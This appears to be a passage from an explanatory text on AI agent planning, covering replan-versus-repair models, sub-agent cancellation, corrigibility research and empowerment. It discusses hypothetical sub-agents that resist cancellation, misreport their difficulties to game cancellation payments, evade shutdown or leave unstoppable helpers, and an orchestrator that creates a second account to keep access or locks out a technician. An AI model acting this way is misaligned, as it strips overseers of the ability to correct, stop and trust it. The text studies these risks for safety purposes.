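The solution is d ≈ 0.651, or about 65% of the plan. Tewari chose these values to draw the figures, so the percentages illustrate how the threshold moves and are not a guide to when a real orchestrator should replan.

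Abandoning is hardly ever the best choice in this case. Even with every action damaged, repair is worth more than 20 until the stability price passes 0.8. But the result depends heavily on W, the value of handing the goal back. If W were 30 and the stability price 0.4, an agent should hand the goal back once about 66% of the plan is damaged. On most of the benchmarks in the previous section, handing a question back unanswered earns nothing, so in this model an agent should almost never do it. For the IT manager, who can call a technician, W may be quite high.

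### How damage spreads through a plan

The damage d is usually larger than the number of actions that failed. If copying the records fails, the orchestrator also has to recheck the test, the switch-over and the deletion, because each depends on the copy. Tewari counts a broken action together with every action that depends on it, directly or through others. If one action breaks at random, the expected count is

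α = 1 + R / n,

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other.

In a single chain of 30 actions, a break in the first action affects all 30, and a break in the last affects only one. The average is (30 + 1) / 2 = 15.5 actions, or 52% of the plan. If the same 30 actions form five independent chains of six, a break can affect only actions in its own chain, and the average falls to (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5 actions, or 12% of the plan.

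At a stability price of 0, the threshold is 32%, so for the average break, replanning is better in the single chain and repair is better in the five chains. In the single chain, however, the choice depends on where the break occurs. A break in any of the first 21 actions affects at least ten actions, so replanning is better, while repair is better for a break in the last nine. In the five chains, even the worst break affects only six actions, or 20%, so repair is always better.

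An orchestrator could therefore make its plans easier to repair by avoiding unnecessary dependencies. The company might split its records into five regional batches and copy, test and switch over each one separately. A fault in one region would then leave the plan for the other four intact.

In these figures, every action that depends on a failed one counts as damaged. Tewari acknowledges that this overstates the damage when there is a substitute for the failed action. For example, if the usual network connection fails and the orchestrator copies the same records over another one, the test and the switch-over can go ahead unchanged.

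### When replanning is nearly free

Language models can produce a new plan in seconds, and Tewari expects the cost to keep falling. Lowering the replanning cost in the baseline case changes the threshold for repair as follows:

| Replanning cost | Threshold at price 0 | Threshold at price 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 65% |
| 1 | 14% | 54% |
| 0 | 0% | 48% |

When replanning uses no resources and there is no penalty for the trouble that changes cause others, the agent should replan after every disturbance, however small. With a penalty of 0.25, it should still repair, rather than replace, a plan that is nearly half damaged. In this model, only that penalty can keep an agent to its old plan once replanning uses no resources.

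This matters for safety because people supervise agents partly by looking at their plans. Suppose the IT manager approves the plan on Monday and tells the support staff on Wednesday that the records will be offline on Thursday night. An hour later, a small delay in the copying prompts the orchestrator to replan, and it adopts a slightly faster plan that moves the switch-over to Thursday afternoon. The new plan is better by the orchestrator's measure, but the staff have already told customers to expect the outage on Thursday night, and the plan the manager approved will no longer be carried out. This can happen even if the orchestrator has no harmful goal, because its objective leaves out how a change of plan affects other people.

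Tewari's remedy is to measure how much each revision changes the plan and penalise the agent accordingly. A fixed penalty for every revision, such as having to get the manager's approval, makes the agent more willing to leave the plan alone. But it doesn't favour repair, the smaller change, over replanning, because it applies equally to both.

The penalty can also be too high. Above about 0.67 in the baseline case, repair beats replanning at every level of damage, so the agent patches a plan even when none of it still works. The penalty is also the same for every action, although moving the switch-over by six hours affects far more people than renaming a log file. Finally, the model doesn't penalize the disruption caused by abandoning a plan, although people who relied on the plan may suffer more when the agent gives up than when it changes the plan. A designer would have to subtract a penalty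 for that disruption from W.

A price also only discourages changes. If the agent expects to gain enough from a new plan, it will pay.

### Living with a worse plan

Some disruptions don't break the plan but only make it worse. Perhaps the copying now takes longer each day because staff are using the old server more. Tewari's simplest version of this case has two periods. Revising the plan costs κ. Keeping it costs θ today and θ again tomorrow, unless a new disruption arrives overnight with probability p. A new disruption would spoil a revised plan just as much as the old one, so it removes the benefit of having revised. The agent should keep the plan if

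θ + (1 − p)θ ≤ κ, or θ ≤ κ / (2 − p).

If revising a plan means a loss of 3 and no new disruption can arrive, the agent should accept a daily loss of up to 1.5 from keeping it. If the chance of a new disruption is one half, that limit rises to 2. Tewari calls this commitment hysteresis, where the agent sensibly keeps a plan it would never choose if starting afresh.

That seems to conflict with Kinny and Georgeff's grid results, where the agent that reconsidered did better when the world changed rapidly. I think a change has different effects in the two settings.

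On the grid, the points the robot was heading for could vanish, leaving nothing to gain from finishing the plan. In Tewari's model, the old plan still reaches the goal, but less efficiently. How bold an agent should be therefore depends on both how quickly the world changes and whether the changes destroy the plan's goal.

Tewari also models a longer run of disruptions, in which every repair adds to a patch debt, an ongoing penalty that grows with the number of repairs since the last fresh plan. Converting the 4,000 garbled names is one patch. If the orchestrator then adds an exception for records with two addresses and another for closed accounts, each later change has to account for all three patches. Replanning clears the debt. The best policy is to repair a few times and then replan, provided the debt can grow large enough to outweigh the extra work of making a new plan. Otherwise, patching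 forever may be best. Tewari assumes that repairs always add to the debt, but notes that a repair that tidies up the plan could reduce it.

### Measuring the damage first

This assumes the agent knows how bad the damage is. Finding out takes work, which is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. In the baseline case with a stability price of 0, suppose the damage is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. An agent that doesn't check should replan, for a payoff of 37.0. An agent that checks can repair if the damage is 20%, for a payoff of 38.4, and replan if it is 80%. Its average payoff is 37.7, so checking is worth up to 0.7 units.

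If the damage is either 40% or 80%, replanning is better in both cases, so checking wouldn't change the decision and a rule of always replanning is sensible. But on Tuesday, the orchestrator might test a small sample of records to see whether the garbling affects a few names or most of the database, because it would repair the plan in the first case and perhaps start again in the second.

In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues built a coarser kind of diagnosis into a travel planner that hands its bookings to a language-model agent. If a booking fails, the agent tries again. If it succeeds but conflicts with the rest of the plan, for instance by breaking the schedule, the system updates its description of the world and replans. A monitoring module checks for such conflicts after every booking. Daneshi and colleagues also suggest avoiding states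 from which no plan can recover, so that replanning stays possible. Deleting the old server's data last follows this advice, because the company can go back to the old copy until then.

### A test on travel plans

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of revising an itinerary after the traveller has accepted it. In 500 cases, a single flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable, and in 125 of these no valid itinerary remained. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, but a valid itinerary remained in all of them.

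The replanning system, LLM-Z3, uses a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary. The repair system, IPyHOPPER, uses no language model. It arranges the itinerary as a tree of tasks, replaces the branch that contains the failed booking, and moves up to a larger branch if that doesn't work. The third system, based on iTIMO, uses a language model to add, replace or delete items in the itinerary. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. The last four rows cover only successful revisions.

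| | Replanning | Tree repair | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Success, several disruptions | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Changes, one disruption | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Changes, several disruptions | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Itinerary kept, one disruption | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Itinerary kept, several disruptions | 57% | 87% | 86% |

After one cancellation, replanning changed between six and seven items where repair changed one, and it succeeded in only one more of the 500 cases. Yuan and colleagues gave the solver no objective for staying close to the old itinerary, so nothing discouraged the extra changes. A replanner with such an objective might keep much more of the itinerary, so replanning doesn't necessarily change this many more items than repair.

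Tewari cites the benchmark as support because repair did about as well as replanning, or better, except when several disruptions struck at once and the replanner had the strongest language model. That fits a threshold in the amount of damage only loosely, and Tewari placed the results on the model's diagram by judgement, without fitting any parameters to them.

Replanning's lead over repair is also small. Replanning solved 186 of the 200 cases and repair solved 178. Both methods solved the same 167 cases, so replanning alone solved 19 and repair alone solved 11. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Repair timed out at 300 seconds on 12 of the 22 cases it failed, so a longer limit might have closed the gap. With either of the other two language models, replanning did worse than repair on these cases.

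Some results fit the theory less well. Tree repair fixed about 96% of the solvable single disruptions to itineraries, with one change on average, so in most cases a substitute flight or hotel left everything that depended on it intact. Tewari had expected damage to spread, since a later flight can make the traveller miss a visit.

The theory also assumes that repairing slight damage takes almost no effort. Tree repair did typically take only about two seconds. But direct editing used about 23,500 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) on average to change a single item, while replanning used about 1,400. If an orchestrator repairs plans by having a language model reread and edit them, repair may use more tokens than replanning even when the damage is trivial, and only a stability price would then favour repair.

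The benchmark can't test patch debt, because all the disruptions in a case arrived together. It does test one form of giving up, because 125 cases had no solution. In those cases the required hotel was unavailable, and the correct response was to report the conflict. Tree repair did so every time, as did the other two systems when they used Gemini. The replanner recognised only 68% of the conflicts with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the editing system recognised 48% with Qwen 3.8 Flash.

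### How persistent people and models are

These calculations don't describe what a language model does when left to decide for itself. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared the persistence of people and five models in a fishing game. In each of 300 rounds, the player receives offers of crab, octopus and fish, and adds one of them to a net. A full net earns a point. The net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching means losing its contents. The offers change gradually and sometimes suddenly, so it can be worth emptying a half-full net and starting again.

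The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to persist. This indifference point is 0 for an ideal player, positive for one who persists too long, and negative for one who switches too soon.

| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
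| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

People held on too long, as psychologists had found before. GPT-5 held on even longer and filled about two fewer nets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched animals too rarely for the calculation, in only 10 of its 40 runs and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched too often.

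Two of the models may resemble people only superficially. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did, but made worse choices when it switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on every measure, though Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that it had seen the public data from the original experiment. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in their main experiment. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

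In the fishing game, nobody relies on the player's choice of animal, so the right stability price is zero, and any persistence beyond the value of what is already in the net loses points. In the server move, the support staff and the invoicing program do rely on the plan. A model with a fixed habit of persisting would persist too long in the fishing game and might switch too readily in the server move. The habit also varies so much between models that replacing one with another could change how an orchestrator treats its commitments.

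Agents can also recognise that a goal has changed without fully acting on the new one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes tests that instructed agents to minimise emissions for a time and then switch to maximising profit. The newer models consistently identified the new goal when the time came, but most still failed to follow it perfectly.

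## Whether a sub-agent will stop when its task is dropped

When the orchestrator dropped the deletion of the old copy on Thursday afternoon, the invoices were safe only if nothing deleted the records anyway, so any sub-agent that had already started the deletion had to stop. Some sub-plans end as soon as the parent drops them, but others involve an agent that has a reason to continue.

### Sub-plans that the parent can end

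Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave an exact description of the obedient kind. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses actions to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They call a course of action that may last many steps an option, and define it by three components:

o = (I, π, β)

The set I contains the situations in which the agent can start the option, π is the rule that picks each action, and β is the probability that the option ends when the agent is in a given situation. For an option that opens a door, I contains the situations with a door present, π has the agent reach for the knob and turn it, and β becomes 1 once the door is open. β can also depend on how long the option has been running, which allows time limits.

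Sutton and colleagues proved that the agent does better by reconsidering at each step than by running every option to its end. It compares Q, the reward it expects if it finishes the current option, with V, the reward it expects if it chooses again now, and interrupts whenever Q is less than V. This never lowers the expected reward, and it raises it wherever there is some chance of an interruption. To see why, we can compare this agent with one that finishes every option. The two behave identically until the first interruption, when the one that finishes the option expects Q and the one that chooses again expects V, which is larger. The same argument applies to every later interruption.

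Sutton, Singh and colleagues tested interruption on two tasks in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*. In the first, an agent crossed an open space using seven options, each of which headed straight for a landmark. The best route that completed every option took 600 steps. With interruptions, the agent cut corners and took 474, while the best possible route took 425. In the second, a simulated aircraft had to observe several sites under shifting cloud before its fuel ran out. Interrupting flights earned more reward than completing each one. It also beat a planner that made a new tour whenever the weather changed but assumed no further changes. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, extended interruption to agents that maximise their average reward over time, a measure that suits tasks without an end.

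The theorem's guarantee covers only what the reward includes. If other people relied on the interrupted option, the reward has to include the harm of disrupting them, or the agent will switch too readily. Q and V also have to be accurate. But the option itself never prevents the interruption, because it has no goal of finishing.

### Coffee, then tea

Suppose a process has the goal of getting caffeine, settles on coffee, and starts another process to get some. The coffee machine turns out to be broken, so the parent decides to have tea instead, but the coffee process still has the goal of getting coffee. If it chooses actions by predicting which ones lead to coffee, it will push for a walk to the coffee shop and may disrupt other processes that get in the way, even though it isn't malfunctioning. It also has a reason to prevent its own cancellation, which would leave it without coffee. This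 is a small case of instrumental convergence.

The parent might deal with this by managing the coffee process. It can confine the process to a sandbox (an environment with limited access to everything else), require reports, keep a kill switch, block certain ideas from consideration, or penalise disobedience. Or it can choose a process that already values honesty, openness and accepting correction, and trust it to work freely. Most real arrangements would fall somewhere between the two.

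The argument for trust is that close management makes agents weaker. To stop an agent from taking a few forbidden actions, a manager often has to block many harmless strategies that resemble them. The agent's attempts then fail unpredictably, and it can't build more complex methods on steps that may not work. If that is right, loosely managed AI systems would tend to outcompete closely managed ones, putting pressure on developers to loosen control. But the evidence that close management weakens agents is informal observation, and the size of the effect probably depends on the task, since denying the record-testing sub-agent access to the payroll server, for example, shouldn't weaken it at all.

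To rely on trust, the parent needs some way to tell which sub-agents deserve it. A record of reliably completing a hundred tasks is little evidence of how a sub-agent will behave when someone cancels one.

One objection is that "subagent" can mean a member of a group that acts together, a process that someone starts for a particular job, or one of several personas inside a single model's reasoning. Only a process that someone starts has a parent that can cancel it, so the conclusions about coffee may not apply to the others.

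Another objection is that human goals may mostly take turns, because elaborate planning in the brain seems to need a shared workspace that serves one goal at a time. On this view, a person's wish for coffee affects behaviour through simple associations until its turn comes, and involves no planning against the wish for tea. Those who think human goals do act like competing agents cite self-deception about status and drives that seem to conflict at the same moment.

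The objection weakens the coffee story as psychology more than as a warning about software, because orchestrators do run sub-agents in parallel, each with its own instructions and context. It also suggests one way to avoid the problem, which is to have a single agent work through its goals in turn, so that no separate process is left pursuing a dropped goal.

### Do sub-goals carry their own limits?

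A sensible person sent out for coffee doesn't behave like the coffee process, and arguably a well-built sub-agent wouldn't either. Imagine a baker who cares only about making one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't care what happens to the oven once the cake is done, but has good reason not to ruin it or break the eggs on the way to buy cocoa powder, because the cake still needs them. The baker wants cocoa only for the cake, so the task of getting it comes with an unstated requirement not to make the other steps harder.

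The limit is broader in a restaurant kitchen, where several cooks work for the restaurant's success and nobody knows what customers will order tomorrow. Each cook should leave clean plates, counter space and money available, because almost any dish may require them, and should put the eggs where the others will look for them. People usually worry that agents will seize resources that are useful for many goals, but here that usefulness is a reason to leave them for others.

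This leads to a proposal to build AI agents that have only goals of this limited kind, with no final goal above them. Such an agent would try not to obstruct what most other agents need for their plans, and would keep its own work predictable and easy to inspect. One suggested experiment is to train a system on varied shared tasks alongside many copies of itself or other systems. The proposal still needs a mathematical definition of these limits.

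The argument also depends on how much the agent knows. The baker knows the whole recipe, but a sub-agent may know only its own part of the plan. Suppose the orchestrator tells a sub-agent to free the disk on the old server without mentioning the invoicing program. "Leave useful things available" doesn't settle what to do, because disk space and customer records are both useful, and the task is to give up one for the other.

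Suppose that freeing the disk is worth 1 unit to the company and that deleting records something still needs does 50 units of harm. If the probability that something needs them is above 1/50, or 2%, the sub-agent should stop and ask. The orchestrator might estimate that probability from a list of the company's programs. The sub-agent has no such list, so even if it sincerely wants not to obstruct the rest of the plan, it doesn't know whether to stop.

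It would help if the orchestrator told the sub-agent the purpose of its task. A sub-agent that has been told coffee was only a way to get caffeine can accept tea instead. This is the open-minded commitment described in the previous section. The orchestrator would also have to pass on any limits that the sub-agent can't work out, such as "ask before deleting anything that another program has read this month".

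Critics of the proposal point out that the cooks cooperate because they share a goal, and that their consideration for one another doesn't make the kitchen a good home for cockroaches. They add that an agent without a final goal might fill the world with batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for almost anything. Defenders reply that the agent would do so only where it didn't interfere with other plans, and would leave the results for others to use, but this doesn't settle whose plans count.

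Another objection is that progress sometimes requires obstruction. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation stops every cook's work for the sake of the restaurant, and an orchestrator that cancels a task does the same to a sub-agent. A rule against obstructing sub-goals therefore needs to specify whose decision prevails when plans conflict, which was the original question about the coffee process.

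### Paying a sub-agent to accept cancellation

A designer might instead try to remove the sub-agent's reason to resist. Suppose a sub-agent earns 1 for finishing its task and has a 90% chance of success, so it expects 0.9 from continuing. If the orchestrator cancels the task, the sub-agent earns c instead. With a probability p of cancellation, its expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0.9 + p × c = 0.9 + p × (c − 0.9).

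The sub-agent gains by making cancellation less likely if c is below 0.9, and more likely if c is above 0.9. The table shows what it gains by changing a 30% chance of cancellation.

| Payment c | Lowering the chance to 10% | Raising the chance to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

A sub-agent that receives a reward of 0.5 for stopping has a reason to hide evidence that its task has become pointless, while one that receives 1.0 has a reason to exaggerate its difficulties. Either could mislead an orchestrator that learns about problems mainly from its sub-agents' reports.

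There is a case for making a sub-agent too willing to stop rather than not willing enough. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes AI systems whose goal is to be shut down, partly because a system that escaped human control would then switch itself off instead of doing harm. The paper acknowledges that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious. A more ordinary problem for an orchestrator is that a sub-agent that prefers cancellation to success may not finish its work.

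No fixed payment stays right for long. If the test of the records goes badly and the chance of success falls to 60%, a payment of 0.9 turns from neutral into a strong inducement to quit. The payment has to follow the sub-agent's expectations, and that is the idea behind utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. The entry *Utility indifference* gives one version of the adjustment:

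θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

U_X and U_Y are the agent's utility functions for normal work and for shutting down, and each maximum is the most the agent can expect under that function. If continuing is worth 0.9 and an orderly shutdown is worth 0.2, θ is 0.7, which raises the value of shutting down to 0.9. If the value of continuing falls to 0.6, θ falls to 0.4. The entry reports that this version is now thought to be flawed, and treats the minus sign in front of one of the agent's own utility functions as a warning.

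Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a simpler weakness using small games between a human and an AI system. The system always obeyed a shutdown instruction but could sometimes avoid the situation in which the human could give one. When it received no reward for shutting down, it avoided that situation. When the reward was large, it shut down even if it was working correctly, so the human gained nothing. When the reward equalled what it expected from continuing, it accepted shutdown if avoiding it carried a small penalty, and avoided shutdown if doing so brought a small gain.

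In the example above, a gain of 0.01 would be enough, because 0.91 is more than 0.90. The sub-agent might get that by using the memory reserved for its stop command to run its test faster. Carey considered continually adjusting the compensating reward to keep the system indifferent, but then its preferences would often not determine what it does. If the human broke every tie, the system would defer to the human whenever shutdown was possible, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous system.

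An agent doesn't need payments to accept being stopped if it treats the instruction to stop as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes an AI system that knows its estimate of what people want may be wrong. If a person tries to switch it off, that suggests the system is mistaken, which gives it a reason of its own to comply. The sub-agent freeing the disk could likewise treat cancellation as a sign that something still needs the records.

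Carey's games show how this reasoning can fail. The system had a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function without knowing it. When it had the error, it ignored the shutdown instruction because it was confident that continuing was best. In half of those cases the human lost 50, and this 5% chance alone lowered the game's expected value by 2.5. The human could gain at most 2 in any round, so no strategy gave a positive expected result. When the system had to obey the instruction whatever it believed, the human could get an expected value of 0.9, as long as the system couldn't bypass the shutdown button.

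### Helpers that nobody can stop

An agent can accept its own cancellation and still leave agents it created running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' corrections despite incentives to resist them. One of its requirements is that any agents the system creates also be corrigible.

Utility indifference doesn't ensure that a sub-agent will stop when its task is dropped. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) explains that before any instruction arrives, an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown could not happen, so it has no reason to prepare for shutdown. Suppose a sub-agent can start either a helper with a stop command or a slightly faster helper without one, and the expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.92. The indifferent sub-agent chooses the faster helper.

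A variant called causal indifference corrects this choice. The agent plans both for a world in which it may continue and for one in which it must stop, while ignoring any influence it has over which of them occurs. If failing to stop carries a penalty of k, the two helpers score as follows:

```
with stop command:       0.90
without stop command:    0.92 − k
```

The agent prefers the helper with a stop command whenever k is greater than 0.02, but it still has no incentive to keep its overseer properly informed. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to meet all six of its requirements for corrigibility, including the one about subagents, but only under several mathematical conditions and with some physical safeguards. Four years later, Carey and Everitt reviewed existing methods and concluded that none reliably made systems accept correction across plausible simple examples.

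They also point out that an obedient agent can avoid cancellation by making it too damaging to stop. If the sub-agent converts the 4,000 garbled names directly in the live database, stopping it halfway leaves the names in two formats, so the orchestrator may let it finish. If it writes the converted names to a separate file, the orchestrator can stop it at any point without harm. Carey and Everitt call an agent cautious if shutting it down would leave the user no worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome. An orchestrator could ask for caution when it hands over a task, much as it asks for a budget.

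Ending a sub-agent's process may not end its work either. If the sub-agent handling the deletion had entered the job in the old server's scheduler on Wednesday, to run on Friday at six, ending the sub-agent on Thursday would leave the job in place. The orchestrator would also have to cancel the job, which it could do only if the sub-agent had recorded the job where the orchestrator could find it.

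## Empowerment as a measure of what an agent can bring about

The damage an agent can do before anyone stops it depends partly on how much its actions can change. The sub-agent freeing disk space can affect one server, while an orchestrator with the administrator password can affect forty. Empowerment measures this difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a general-purpose objective for simulated animals and robots. They had noticed that money, status among chimpanzees and a choice of moves in Othello are all useful because they let whoever has them do many different things.

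### How many bits an action carries

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as a message and the later state of the world as the signal received. The more an observer could learn about the actions from that state, the more the actions influenced it. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

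Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose whether to send a server the command "run" or "stop". If the server always obeys, its state afterwards shows which command the agent sent, so the state carries 1 bit of information about the action. If the server keeps running whichever command the agent sends, its state carries 0 bits. If a technician reverses one command in ten at random, the state matches the command 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits.

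This quantity is the mutual information between the action A and the later state S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S), the entropy of S, is the uncertainty about the later state before we know the action. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. In the technician example, the server is equally likely to be running or stopped, so H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the command still leaves a 10% chance of the opposite state, so H(S | A) is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. The difference, H(S) − H(S | A), is 0.53 bits.

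Mutual information also depends on the agent's habits. If the agent always sends "run", even an obedient server's state carries 0 bits, because there was never any doubt about the command. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure what an agent could do, so they took the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would give. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. For a sequence of n actions starting at time t, empowerment is

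E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ),

where the maximum is over all probabilities with which the agent might pick each sequence Aⁿ, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the state that its sensors report n steps later.

Flipping a fair coin is the best way to choose between the two commands, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit with the obedient server and 0.53 bits with the technician. If the technician reversed every command, the agent's empowerment would be 1 bit, because it could send the opposite of the command it wanted carried out.

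### Counting the states within reach

If every sequence of actions has one certain outcome, H(S | A) is 0 and empowerment is the largest possible value of H(S). Entropy is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their review, *Empowerment*, that empowerment in a world without chance is therefore log₂ N, so each extra bit means the agent can reach twice as many states.

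In Klyubin and colleagues' first example, an agent on an open grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. It can reach five cells in one step, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and 13 cells in two steps, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, walls reduce these to three cells (1.58 bits) and six cells (2.58 bits).

```
two steps in the open        two steps from a corner

        □
      □ □ □
    □ □ ■ □ □                    ■ □ □
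      □ □ □                      □ □
        □                        □

  13 cells, 3.70 bits          6 cells, 2.58 bits
```

Having many actions doesn't help an agent if they all lead to the same place. The agent here has 5 × 5 = 25 sequences of two actions but can reach only 13 cells, since moving left and then right has the same result as staying put.

The same count shows what the administrator password does in the server move. Suppose all the machines are running, and that one action can stop a machine, lock its users out or wipe it. Each machine then has four possible states. An orchestrator with access to only the two servers it needs can reach far fewer combinations than one with access to all forty machines:

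| | Two machines | Forty machines |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 7 states, 2.81 bits | 121 states, 6.92 bits |
| Forty actions | 16 states, 4 bits | about 10²⁴ states, 80 bits |

With forty actions, the password adds 76 bits, none of which the orchestrator needs for moving the records.

The table also shows that empowerment depends on the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. In a 100-cell maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and ten-step empowerment from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. Over a long enough horizon, the agent could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so a dead end and a crossroads would both have an empowerment of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits.

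Empowerment also depends on what the agent's sensor reports. When Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the open grid, the agent's five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box, but only if the sensor reported the box's position. When the sensor reported only the agent's own position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere.

In the server example, the description covers only whether each machine is running, stopped, locked or wiped. If it also recorded which of the 200,000 customer records exist, an orchestrator that could delete them one by one would have about 200,000 bits of empowerment, given enough actions, and the 76 bits from the password would be a tiny fraction of the total. Anyone using empowerment to judge whether an agent has too much access therefore has to decide first which differences between states to count.

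### Authority, skill and the ability to reach goals

Empowerment differs from authority because its formula doesn't include what the company has permitted. If the IT manager tells the orchestrator to leave the other 38 machines alone but doesn't change the password, the orchestrator has less authority and its empowerment is still 80 bits.

The formula doesn't include skill either, because it uses the best possible way of choosing actions, whether or not the agent would find it. An orchestrator that has the password but gets every command wrong still scores 80 bits, while an expert orchestrator with read-only access scores 0 for control over the state of the machines.

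The ability to achieve goals is harder to separate from empowerment, since both seem to grow with the number of options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case where they diverge. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot controls which of the person's actions work.

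Under one policy, the robot blocks the way to all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the robot freezes the switches and lets the person go to any goal at any of the three steps. That gives 4 × 3 = 12 histories, plus one in which the person never goes, for a total of 13, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. Empowerment is higher under the first policy, where the person can't reach any goal, than under the second, where the person can reach whichever goal they have.

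Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, while Klyubin and colleagues count only final states. The difference doesn't affect the ranking. The person can leave the switches in 64 different settings (6 bits) but can end up in only five places under the second policy (2.32 bits).

The case depends on the environment containing many useless things to control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, and ranked the situations in each by empowerment and by how attainable the goals were. The correlation they report means that the two rankings put about four in five pairs of situations in the same order. So even without useless switches, the situation with the most empowerment is often not the one in which the goals are most attainable.

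### An agent that maximises its own empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues sum up the objective as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Salge and colleagues' review gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. An agent with this objective moves towards states from which it could do more, but the objective doesn't require it to do any of those things. For example, an orchestrator might collect administrator rights over 40 machines and use only two of them.

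The agent can also gain empowerment by changing itself. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagine an animal that lives in complete darkness. If eyes use up resources, selection for empowerment would remove them. But if the animal could produce a flash of light, it would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were useful. An orchestrator might similarly install tools and monitoring programs that its task doesn't require.

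An agent that maximises its empowerment has a reason to prevent anything that would reduce its control. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a predator by assuming that once it has eaten the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect, so the agent's empowerment is zero. Switching off an orchestrator would also reduce its empowerment to zero. Suppose an orchestrator's access to the servers expires at six on Friday. If it maximises its empowerment over the next day, then on Friday afternoon it has a reason to create a second account for itself, even though nobody gave it the goal of keeping access.

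The agent has no comparable reason to finish the move, because its empowerment would be low once the records were moved and its access ended. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent of this kind won't seek out a low-empowerment state, even if its designers want that state.

Other people can also reduce an agent's control. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, a study of simulated agents, found that interacting with an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers empowerment, so an agent that maximises its own empowerment avoids colliding with others. This is harmless in a corridor, but the agent with the two commands would gain 0.47 bits of empowerment by locking out the technician, even if the reversals that look random to the agent are correcting its mistakes.

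An agent need not be hostile to behave this way. Each reachable state adds one to the count, so a state in which the payroll server has been wiped counts as much as one in which everybody gets paid. The formula has no term for which states people want or whom the agent's control would harm. Later sections discuss having an agent maximise a person's empowerment instead, and penalising it for gaining its own.

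### What simulated agents have done

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani put agents that maximised empowerment into a block world modelled on the game Minecraft. The agents had no instruction to build, but they rearranged the blocks to suit whatever body they had. They also dealt with hazards, to survive and to make more of the world accessible.

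Calculating empowerment exactly soon becomes impractical because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions available at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million sequences. Salge and colleagues therefore tried sampling sequences at random and counting the different states they reached. This tends to miss states that few sequences reach. If 91% of sequences lead to one state and 1% lead to each of nine others, a sample of 100 finds only about 6.7 of the ten states on average. This error matters for a safety check because few sequences are likely to end with a working administrator password.

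When several agents interact, one agent's control can reduce another's. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (April 2026), Shah, Polani and colleagues joined two simulated pendulums with an elastic tendon and had each maximise control over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. Pendulums of similar strength could both reach the upright position, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant one. Neither pendulum had an objective concerning the other, so the domination was a by-product of each maximising control over its own angle.

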